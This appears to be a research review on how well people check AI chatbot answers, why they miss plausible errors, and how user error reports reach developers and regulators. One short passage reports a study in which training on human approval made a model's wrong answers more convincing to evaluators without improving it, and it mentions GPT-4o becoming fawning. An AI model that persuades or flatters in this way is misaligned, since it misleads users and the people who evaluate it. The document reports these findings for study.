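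Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting a second AI because participants who did so were more accurate overall, but their results support this only weakly. The benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was already right. Participants also did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than they usually did, so people who are good at such questions may simply be more likely to consult a second AI. In F-Secure's survey, 35.3% of users said they had used AI to fact-check AI. F-Secure points out that asking the same system twice is not an independent check.

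The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. Its estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but just missed statistical significance. The researchers suggest that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when other sources contradict it, but it may instead make them more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot says. Warmth had no clear effect on accuracy.

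On a typical question, more than 60% of participants opened at least one outside page. Everyday checking is probably rarer, since most people don't have a search button beside each answer and aren't paid for being right. Most people invited left the survey when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

### Checks that depend on suspicion

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd or contradicts what they know. Far more people may do this in practice, since 47.3% of F-Secure's users said they don't question a response further if it sounds right. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for something suspicious may not check an answer whose only errors are hard to spot.

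Suppose that a model makes 100 errors, of which 20 look odd and 80 look normal. A user checks every odd-looking answer and one in twenty of the rest. The user therefore checks 24 errors and leaves 76 unchecked. If the developer then removes only 15 of the odd-looking errors, 85 errors remain. With the same habits, the user checks nine of them and still leaves 76 unchecked. The share of errors checked falls from 24% to 11% because the developer removed only errors that the user would have checked anyway.

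Real improvements won't be this lopsided, but a developer probably does find clumsy errors easier to notice and fix than plausible ones.

Users who check mainly the answers that look odd also get misleading feedback. Nearly all the errors they find will be in odd-looking answers, so they may reasonably conclude that they can tell when a chatbot is wrong. They would have to check some answers that look fine to discover the errors they miss.

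### Stakes, time and responsibility

Checking everything would take away much of the point of using AI. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents didn't check because "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". A simple rule for when a check is worth making is

p × d × L > k

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the recognition rate, L the loss from relying on a wrong answer, and k the cost of checking. If 2% of answers are wrong and a check reveals half of those, it is worth spending up to $10 to check an answer when a mistake would cost $1,000. When a mistake would cost $5, a check is worth five cents. So a low checking rate isn't necessarily foolish. Some respondents did reason roughly like this. They didn't check when they used AI for entertainment, and did when the result was for work or a mistake would embarrass them.

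Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week to describe real examples. They gave 936 and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. They were less likely to report it when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were more confident that they could do it themselves. The rule predicts both results, because people who are confident in the AI have a low estimate of p, and people who know the subject are more likely to spot a mistake (a higher d).

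The 59% includes more than checking, because Lee and colleagues also counted activities such as setting clear goals and improving a prompt as critical thinking. They had also shown participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have helped them remember doing it. Only 114 of the 319 participants described comparing an answer with outside sources, and 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited.

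People said they thought critically because they wanted to do good work and avoid harmful mistakes, among other reasons. The obstacles included time pressure, a feeling that checking wasn't part of the job, and not knowing enough about a subject to improve the AI's answer. F-Secure's users put less weight on time. When asked what stops them from checking, 19.2% said it takes too long, while 37.5% said they had no reliable source to check against. The lack of a reliable source is hard to fix with reminders, and it is likely to be worst for people asking about something they don't understand.

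It is unclear how much the stakes affect whether people check AI answers. Workers in Lee and colleagues' survey said they relied on AI more in routine or low-stakes tasks. F-Secure asserts that people check no more carefully when a subject is sensitive, but its published figures compare types of user, not subjects. Among people who use AI for many kinds of task, 41.4% rarely or never check its answers, compared with 25.8% of people who use it only for certain tasks. Wide use may lead people to trust the tool in general, or people who already checked little may be more willing to use it widely. A third of all users ask chatbots for personal advice about health, money or relationships.

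In the same survey, 89.5% of users said that checking is fully or mostly their own job, but about a third as many said they do it regularly, so feeling responsible is evidently not enough. People may check more when they have to answer to somebody else. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked because company policy required it or because the work was going to a client.

Without that kind of pressure, people who pass AI output on to others have less reason to check it than the recipients would like. The sender bears the whole cost of checking, k, but often only part of the loss, L. If a mistake would cost the sender $100 and the recipient $900, a check with the same error rates as before is worth $10 to the two of them together, but the sender has reason to spend only $1 on it. Of F-Secure's users, 20.8% said they had shared an AI answer before verifying it.

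## Why people miss errors they look at

Someone who checks a wrong answer can still accept it, which lowers the recognition rate, d. A high rate alone doesn't show that a person can tell wrong answers from right ones, because someone who called every answer wrong would score 100%.

### Telling wrong answers from right ones

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes between how well a person can tell wrong answers from right ones and how readily they flag an answer. Suppose each answer seems wrong to the reader to some degree. Wrong answers seem more wrong on average, but some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. The reader flags every answer that seems wrong enough to pass a threshold. Flagging a wrong answer is a *hit*, and flagging a right one is a *false alarm*.

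If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, two formulas describe the reader. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies them to checking AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H, the recognition rate, is the share of wrong answers the reader flags, and F is the share of right answers flagged. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The *sensitivity*, d′ (pronounced "d-prime", and not the same as d), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the reader can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The threshold, c, is positive for someone reluctant to flag answers and negative for someone quick to flag them.

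Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured how often people disagree with an AI system's scores when they are wrong and when they are about right. The system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves, then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had warned them that the system could be wrong, but not that some of its scores had been deliberately changed by at least two points. The participants disagreed with 44% of the 26 changed scores and 10% of the 80 scores that were about right.

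These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, which means the experts could tell the two groups apart to some extent but leaned toward accepting what they saw. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

In everyday use, most of their flags would be mistaken. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, people with these rates flag 22 of the 50 and 95 of the 950 right ones, so about 19% of their flags are right. In the study, almost 60% of flags were right because about a quarter of the scores in the comparison were planted errors.

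People can catch more errors by lowering their threshold, but if their sensitivity stays the same they pay for it in false alarms:

| Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged (d′ = 1.13) | Share of flags that are right, if 5% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 30% |
| 44% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 19% | 14% |
| 80% | 39% | 10% |
| 95% | 70% | 7% |

Where to set the threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. In a slightly simplified form of the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a reader should flag an answer when the impression it gives is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one, where

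β = (share right / share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 5% of answers are wrong, the first fraction is 19. The EduPanel experts' threshold corresponds to a β of about 2.2, which would be best at that error rate if missing an error were about eight times as bad as raising a false alarm. Someone reading advice about a drug dose should probably flag more answers than the experts did, and someone settling an argument about a film should flag fewer.

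A better threshold can't make up for low sensitivity (d′), though. To increase sensitivity, a reader needs better evidence, such as the source an answer cites, and rereading the same text more suspiciously doesn't provide any.

### When the chatbot answers first

Unlike the EduPanel experts, chatbot users often see the AI's answer before they have formed their own opinion. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave report three experiments with 1,372 people, who solved seven puzzles that each had a quick, tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way.

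People with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened it. People with access were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

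The errors in this test were hard to recognize because the chatbot gave the wrong answers people were already inclined to give. Some people who followed a wrong answer would have reached it without help. But the researchers chose at random which puzzles the chatbot got wrong, so the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is good evidence that wrong answers did harm.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. When the chatbot was available, they solved 38.9% of the puzzles, compared with 51.9% for people without a time limit. They followed wrong answers about as often as people without a limit did (72.3% against 74.6%). Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people less selective.

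Incentives and feedback helped much more. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also rejected fewer right answers (7.8% against 12.4%), so they were better at telling the two apart as well as more willing to object. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Even with both, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and chatbot users outside a laboratory rarely get either.

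#### Is it irrational to defer?

A person who follows a source that is usually right may be acting sensibly. Shaw and Nave accept this, and their results support it. People's accuracy averaged about 51% across right and wrong chatbot answers, so even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, they did slightly better than people working alone. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have solved about 69% of the puzzles.

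Deferring to a chatbot that is right 95% of the time can be good for the user, but a user who does so will miss most of its errors. A low detection rate therefore doesn't show that people are lazy or stupid, and telling them to think harder may not be in their interest.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to rule out sensible deference by asking questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. In the first, people without a chatbot declined 36% of the time, and people who could ask one declined 6% of the time. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%.

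A later experiment also measured accuracy and confidence, and found that access to the chatbot cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked the chatbot slightly less often and followed it less, but those with access still got only 17% right, compared with 33% for those without. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, much like Google's AI Overviews, and people without money at stake declined only 1% of the time.

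These results rule out the explanation that people deferred because the advice was good. But people may have reasonably expected it to be good, since nobody had told them that this chatbot was very unreliable on film details. They could still have asked themselves how a chatbot would know the color of a uniform, though that is a fairly demanding thing to expect of people who have mostly seen chatbots answer correctly.

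#### Rejecting errors without recognizing them

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's behave very differently. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which 1,229 people made more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and the truth of news headlines. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it wrongly contradicted a person's first judgment, people kept their own answer 80% of the time.

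The 80% mostly reflects stubbornness rather than skill at recognizing errors, because people also stuck to their own answer 66% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong. The figure leaves out cases in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to object. With those included, people ended up with the right answer roughly 45% of the time when the AI was wrong.

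Lay people were somewhat better at telling accurate medical advice from inaccurate advice in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The researchers showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot conversations about five health problems, ten with accurate advice and five with inaccurate advice. Overall, participants rejected 58% of the inaccurate advice and 14% of the accurate advice. They rejected 77% of the inaccurate advice about heartburn, but only 42% of the inaccurate advice about chest pain and about a headache with disturbed vision. In the headache case, 36% thought the inaccurate advice was accurate.

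An AI had written the bad advice on request, which may have made the errors unusually obvious. The researchers also decided what was accurate without asking a clinician. By contrast, an earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), found that participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as answers from doctors.

Hits and false alarms make it possible to compare these results, although the tasks were too different for a ranking of the people:

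| People and situation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EduPanel experts | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Lay people judging medical advice (Denecke and Gabarron) | 58% | 14% | 1.3 |
| Puzzle solvers, first experiment (Shaw and Nave) | 20% | 7% | 0.6 |
| Puzzle solvers, third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Puzzle solvers, third experiment, incentives and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |
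| People whom the AI contradicted (Berger and colleagues) | 80% | 66% | 0.4 |

The highest recognition rate in the table goes with one of the lowest sensitivities. Sensitivity was relatively high in the two studies where researchers explicitly asked people to judge the AI's output, EduPanel and the study by Denecke and Gabarron. Everyday use looks more like the puzzle experiments, where people wanted an answer and judging the chatbot was incidental. Shaw made a related point in an interview for Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that showing people a ready-made AI answer is not the same as letting them decide when to consult a real assistant.

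### Which errors are hardest to recognize

Users say they spot hallucinations mostly through bad writing or obvious nonsense. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and more than half of those gave poor content quality as the main sign. Another 14% didn't know whether they had. One said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." People who haven't noticed any hallucinations can't say much more than that from experience alone.

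How hard an error is to recognize depends largely on what a person needs in order to see it. The order below, from easiest to hardest, is rough because it combines studies of quite different tasks.

| Kind of error | What a person needs to recognize it |
|---|---|
| A source that doesn't exist | Access to the right catalog or database |
| A real source that the answer misdescribes | The source, and the ability to understand it |
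| A wrong detail that is plausible | The true value |
| Flawed reasoning | The ability to work the problem out again |
| An omission | An independent idea of what should be there |
| A poor specialist judgment | Training in the field |

Nonexistent sources are the easiest errors to catch because searching for a source takes little knowledge and usually gives a clear result. But the person still has to draw the right conclusion from that result, and the lawyer in *Mata* did not.

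Finding that a cited source exists can reassure a reader who goes no further. The citation may lead to a real page or court decision that doesn't support the claim, and only someone who reads it will discover this. Xu and colleagues found unsupported claims of this kind in Google's AI summaries. A lay reader may be able to check a claim against a newspaper article but not against a statistical paper.

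A wrong detail is hard to notice when it could easily have been true. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 people judged 120 items each and got 84% right. They found false relations between things slightly easier to detect than false attributes of a thing. Participants knew they were looking for hallucinations, so 84% is probably higher than people manage in ordinary reading.

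Care alone isn't enough to catch errors, because nobody can tell that a plausible figure is wrong just by thinking about how plausible it is. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted 346 false figures in financial material and had five AI models look for them. The models caught 71% to 98% of the false percentages, because a shift of at least 30 points often looks absurd. They caught only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts. One of these, Boeing's cost of goods sold, was off by 12.8%, which is well within the normal range for the industry. People may do better or worse than these models.

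A reader may be able to find a flaw in reasoning from the text alone. The puzzles in Shaw and Nave's experiments required no outside facts, but checking the chatbot's answer meant solving the puzzle again, and its explanation made that step easy to skip. Reasoning errors are also the ones a reader is most likely to share with the AI, as happened when the chatbot gave the wrong answer that intuition suggested.

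An omission leaves the reader no suspicious sentence to check. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded speech, explains that the reader has to recognize what is absent. Omissions may also have little effect on a reader's overall impression of a document. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which raters judged the AI's summaries to be as good overall as the physicians', even though the AI's contained more errors, mostly omissions, and the raters scored them higher for potential harm.

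Specialist judgment comes last because a lay person may be able to check it only by asking a specialist. Someone can look up whether a medicine exists, and its usual dose, without being able to tell whether it is right for a patient with two other illnesses. Many errors in law and programming are probably similar. The cited case is real, or the program runs, but it is the wrong choice for the situation.

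### Do experts solve the problem?

Experts have an advantage, but wrong advice can remove much of it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
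|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real system, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes at work.

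Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy below what people achieved without AI. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. But being good at a task doesn't necessarily make someone good at judging advice about it. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how well they told right advice from wrong or how readily they accepted advice.

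Experts can also all miss the same error. One video in the EduPanel study placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but DNA is copied before meiosis begins. All 12 experts, whose expertise was in teaching, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while EduPanel flagged it. One expert remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge. A label like "expert review" easily hides this kind of mismatch between the reviewers' expertise and the subject.

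Specialists also miss errors in their own field. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, AI models examined recently published cancer guidelines and found mathematically invalid scoring formulas and incorrect definitions of tumor stages that human reviewers had missed.

People can also recognize an error without acting on it. The EduPanel experts changed their own scores in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% of cases after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often noticed a problem without revising anything. That was reasonable here, because the experts had already scored the videos themselves and had no reason to change their scores after rejecting a false one. It would be a failure if the AI's version were used unless someone changed it, as with a drafted letter.

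There is decent evidence that expert review can work. *For the record* found that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomized trial of a medical AI called AMIE, in which cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The paper also reports that cardiologists overseeing the system usually identified its hallucinations, and that cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% includes only the hallucinations that cardiologists reported, so the true rate could be higher.

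Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed 56 health professionals at a Romanian hospital who used AI for clinical documents at least weekly, and 64% said they had encountered an error that could have affected a patient. Some of the other 36% may not have encountered such an error, while others may have missed one.

#### What ordinary users know

Ordinary users also know things that experts don't. Some of AMIE's hallucinations were assumptions about a patient's sex. The patient would spot that mistake at once, while a cardiologist would have to check the record. A patient reading a discharge summary may likewise notice a missing allergy that a doctor who had never met them could overlook, because the patient knows what should be there without relying on the summary.

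In studies of bias by Shen, DeVos and their colleagues, users also noticed faults that developers or researchers had missed. People are the experts on their own lives, towns and jobs, so they can catch errors about these in an answer even if they can't judge the medical or legal reasoning that follows.

Personal knowledge can also mislead people, as it apparently did for those who felt familiar with a topic in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Knowing one's own allergies is different from feeling familiar with a subject, but both can make an answer seem easy to judge.

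### Do better models make errors harder to see?

Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on human approval could make its wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators without making the model better at the task. They tested this on reading comprehension and programming questions, using models that are now long out of date.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a later and less direct source, argues that people take success in one area as a sign of broader competence, and that showing a model's reasoning step by step can make them more confident in it and more willing to defer. If so, a model that becomes excellent at common tasks may gain trust on tasks where it is still poor, and users would find its errors there harder to recognize even if the errors looked the same as before.

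Errors may also become harder to see as AI systems take on longer jobs. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, the best model caught 87% of errors in raw figures, before other AI agents had worked the figures into a report. The researchers project that it would catch only 60% to 65% in the finished report, where the numbers have turned into prose and conclusions.

Denecke and Gabarron found that a chatbot's tone had little influence on how people judged it, and that people saw it as confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. So polished language may not be why people miss errors, although the conversations in that study were short and nobody's health depended on them.

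Better models also make fewer errors, which can easily outweigh a fall in how often people recognize them. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three newer models, which often answered correctly where the older chatbot had failed. All three still got the hardest question wrong.

Suppose an older model gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000, and people who check them recognize 44% and miss 28. A newer model gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000, but they are subtler, so people recognize only 25% and miss 15. Users are better off with the newer model because they miss fewer errors. But if they still flag 10% of right answers, they raise 98 false alarms while catching five errors. Only about one flag in twenty is correct, compared with almost one in five for the older model.

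## How user reports reach developers and regulators

A user who recognizes an error can report it in at least six ways. They differ in who reads the report, what evidence comes with it and how it tends to get lost.

| Route | Who reads the report | Evidence it usually carries | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | The organization that runs the product | The exchange itself, sometimes with a comment | Most users never press it, and a bare thumbs-down doesn't identify the error |
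| Customer support | Support staff | The user's account of one case | Staff settle the case without looking for a pattern |
| Public post | Anyone who comes across it | A screenshot or a story | Few people share it, or nobody can verify it |
| Incident database | Editors, researchers and other developers | News coverage | The error never makes the news |
| Flaw report | The developer's technical staff | Steps for reproducing the fault | The developer doesn't reply or act |
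| Report to a regulator | Officials | A formal statement | The error is too small to meet the legal definition |

Feedback buttons take little effort to use and can send the developer the exchange itself, so nobody has to reconstruct it. Developers also train models on users' ratings, which helped make GPT-4o fawning. A company that receives few enough comments can follow up on each one. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, a tool that drafts clinical notes. Its users sent more than 107 comments in about three months, and the project team linked each one to an internal investigation. One comment led engineers to change a prompt so that the tool would distinguish past medication orders from current ones. Other comments were misunderstandings or requests for new features. A report that one patient's data had contaminated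 another's took longer to investigate because the cause was unclear.

Handling complaints one at a time can hide what they have in common. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank or lender concerned, which has to respond. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues say they know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from these complaints as a group, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. An AI company's support desk could easily have the same problem.

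Public posts can put more pressure on a company, but they are often weak evidence. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, which draws on Reddit discussions, describes its material as self-reported and impossible to verify independently.

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, modeled on aviation's accident records, to let developers learn from each other's failures. Many entries concern how people used a system more than any particular output. One records that New Orleans police used banned facial-recognition software. That may be a useful warning to other cities, but a wrong answer to somebody's private question will rarely get into such a collection.

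### How often doctors report a faulty note

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often doctors commented on notes drafted by an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a medical appointment and writes the clinical note. At a large US hospital system, 470 doctors used Abridge's scribe in 50,123 appointments between June 2024 and October 2025. They could type a comment about any note inside the app, and did so for 467 appointments, or 0.93%.

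All the comments came from 55 doctors, one of whom wrote 151. The other 415 doctors wrote none.

The researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the other 390 by subject. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medication: misspelled drug names, wrong doses, and instructions too vague to follow, for example on how to taper a drug. Doctors also reported invented medical conditions, missing discussions of surgical risks, and statements attributed to the wrong person. About a quarter of the 390 were about wording or layout, so the term "safety-related" fits the set only loosely.

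The second-largest group, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine. It appears to reflect one sleep specialist who commented a lot, so it doesn't show that the scribe was worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

Nobody counted the errors that doctors noticed, so the 0.93% is neither the scribe's error rate nor the reporting rate, r. If doctors noticed an error in 10% of the notes, or about 5,000 notes, 390 comments would make r about 8%. If they noticed errors in half the notes, r would be under 2%. Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct a note without reporting the error, which makes it only a private catch.

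### Turning reports into evidence

Dai and colleagues propose acting on patterns among reports through *aggregated individual reporting*, which needs an administrator to collect and combine the reports. They know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

The effect of user reports depends largely on who runs the reporting system. A developer knows when it changed the product and can fix problems, but it can also ignore the reports or define the problem too narrowly. An outside body can apply legal or media pressure, but may know little beyond what the reports contain. A hospital that buys an AI scribe can't rewrite the software, but it can press the vendor and change how its doctors use the scribe.

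Two narrower projects show what combined reports can achieve. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos being watched, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, helped drivers organize and influenced legislation.

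#### Does one group suffer more harm?

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms unusually often. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. The two are related as follows:

share of reports / share of users = relative harm × relative reporting

A group's relative harm is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its relative reporting is its number of reports per case of harm divided by the average number. Reports alone show only the product of the two.

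Suppose a system has 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 (20%) belong to a certain group, and that nobody makes false reports.

| What is really happening | People harmed (group / others) | Reports (group / others) | Group's share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group suffers harm twice as often as others and reports it equally readily | 200 / 400 | 20 / 40 | 33% |
| The group suffers harm twice as often but reports it half as readily | 200 / 400 | 10 / 40 | 20% |
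| The group suffers harm equally often but reports it twice as readily | 100 / 400 | 20 / 40 | 33% |

A group sends the same number of reports whether it is harmed twice as often or is twice as willing to report. If a group that makes up 20% of users is harmed twice as often as others but is half as willing to report, it sends 20% of the reports, as its size predicts, and the problem doesn't show up in the counts. This could easily happen if people don't know the reporting scheme exists, can't use it in their own language or expect nobody to listen.

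The test allows for differences in reporting by assuming a limit on how large they are. Suppose members of a group send at most 1.25 times as many reports per case of harm as the average user. If the group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users, its rate of harm must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. An administrator can't tell from the reports whether the limit is realistic. In the scribe study, one doctor out of 470 wrote almost a third of the comments, so an administrator would need a good reason to assume that reporting is nearly equal.

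A group can also be overrepresented by chance, and an administrator who looks after every report has many opportunities to see a fluke. One version of the test handles this like a series of bets. Suppose the administrator wants to know whether the group's true share of reports is above 25%, which is 1.25 times its share of users. The administrator starts with an imaginary $1, multiplies it by 1.3 whenever a report comes from the group, and multiplies it by 0.9 whenever one doesn't. If the true share is exactly 25%, the bets break even on average:

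0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1

The money then has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, however long the betting continues. If it does, the administrator raises an alarm. In the example, after 20 reports from the group and 40 from others, $1 would have grown to only about $2.80. If a third of all reports kept coming from the group, an alarm would take roughly 135 reports. The actual test adjusts the size of its bets along the way and sets a higher threshold than $10 when it examines many groups, since each group is another chance for a false alarm.

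Dai and colleagues tried several versions on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the reports in the order they had arrived. Depending on the version and how much overrepresentation it required, the first alarm came after 34 to 111 reports, which would have been between late February and late April 2021. It was always for men aged 18 to 29, a group that later research confirmed was at higher risk.

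That is fast, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They could also estimate each group's size from government figures on who had been vaccinated. A chatbot developer may know how many users it has in each country but not their age or health, and an outside administrator may have none of this information. The test also takes longer to find a smaller group than a larger one that is equally overrepresented in the reports.

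### Helping ordinary users investigate

Some researchers try to improve reports before users send them. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes IndieLabel, a tool that Michelle Lam and colleagues built for auditing Perspective API, which websites use to rate how toxic comments are. A user rates about 20 comments, and IndieLabel predicts how that person would rate many more. It then shows where Perspective's ratings differ from these predictions, so the user can look for patterns without reading every comment. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour and produces a report for the developer.

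The 17 people who tried the auditing tool, none of them technical experts, found the same sorts of problems as earlier expert audits and some new ones, such as the toxicity classifier Perspective wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs. Participants also disagreed, for instance about whether a slur for people with intellectual disabilities is acceptable when nobody uses it as an insult. Developers can't settle such disagreements by counting reports.

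*WeAudit* helps people examine image generators by placing the results of two prompts side by side. One participant saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people", which were of much higher quality. In the study, 45 students submitted 164 reports, 74% of which relied on a comparison. More than two-thirds of the labels students used for affected groups were race or gender, so even with help they mostly focused on familiar categories.

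The researchers then paid 84 people to check the reports. On average, about 80% of checkers said they understood why the reporter considered an image harmful. In a few cases, most checkers didn't understand but the whole research team did, possibly because few checkers belonged to the same group as the reporter. Filtering reports by majority vote may therefore remove some that only a minority of users could have made.

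Ten people who evaluate AI systems in industry read the students' reports and found them useful for understanding who might object to an image and why. Several wanted to use parts of the tool in their own work. However, they gave these reactions in interviews, and the study didn't track whether any report led to a fix.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to make a shopping chatbot fail, for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. The AI suggested prompts, judged whether the chatbot had failed and drafted the students' reports. With this help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, although 35 of them did not succeed either way.

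The students accepted most of what the AI gave them. They submitted 150 of the 160 reports it drafted without changing a word, and when it flagged a failure, they chose the AI's category for it 96% of the time. The AI flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, but only 51 counted as successful attacks, though the two figures may use different definitions of failure. Still, some students thought the AI flagged harmless answers, and a developer reading their reports would have trouble telling which judgments were the students' own.

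Park and colleagues also interviewed four industry practitioners. Before acting on a list of failures, the practitioners wanted to know what the students had tested, whether the same attack would still work after a fix, and how reliable the auditing AI was.

### What drug safety does differently

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of side effects that go unreported to the authorities. The median estimate was 94%.

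Such reports can still be useful because regulators can look for changes and unusual patterns without a complete count. If people consistently report 6% of cases, a side effect that becomes three times as common will produce three times as many reports. Staff at the US vaccine reporting system look for side effects that people report more often than expected, then investigate them. But publicity can create a false signal by making people more willing to report.

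This kind of reporting is harder to apply to AI. A vaccine stays much the same from month to month, while a developer may change a chatbot without users noticing. Patients usually notice a rash even if they don't know the cause, but someone who believes a false answer may notice nothing. AI's role in a harm can also be hard to see. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes a Duke Health speaker as saying that health systems still have no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety problem.

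Drug manufacturers must report side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration, while doctors and patients may do so if they wish. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends a similar mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and users could report anything else. The paper recommends starting with narrow definitions because broad ones could overwhelm officials with trivial reports.

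They also stress protecting people who report. US aviation's voluntary system gives pilots some immunity from penalties such as losing their license, whereas the AI Incident Database offers no formal protection. Most chatbot users don't need protection, but a lawyer or doctor who has relied on a wrong answer has a reason not to report it.

### Flaw reports and the law

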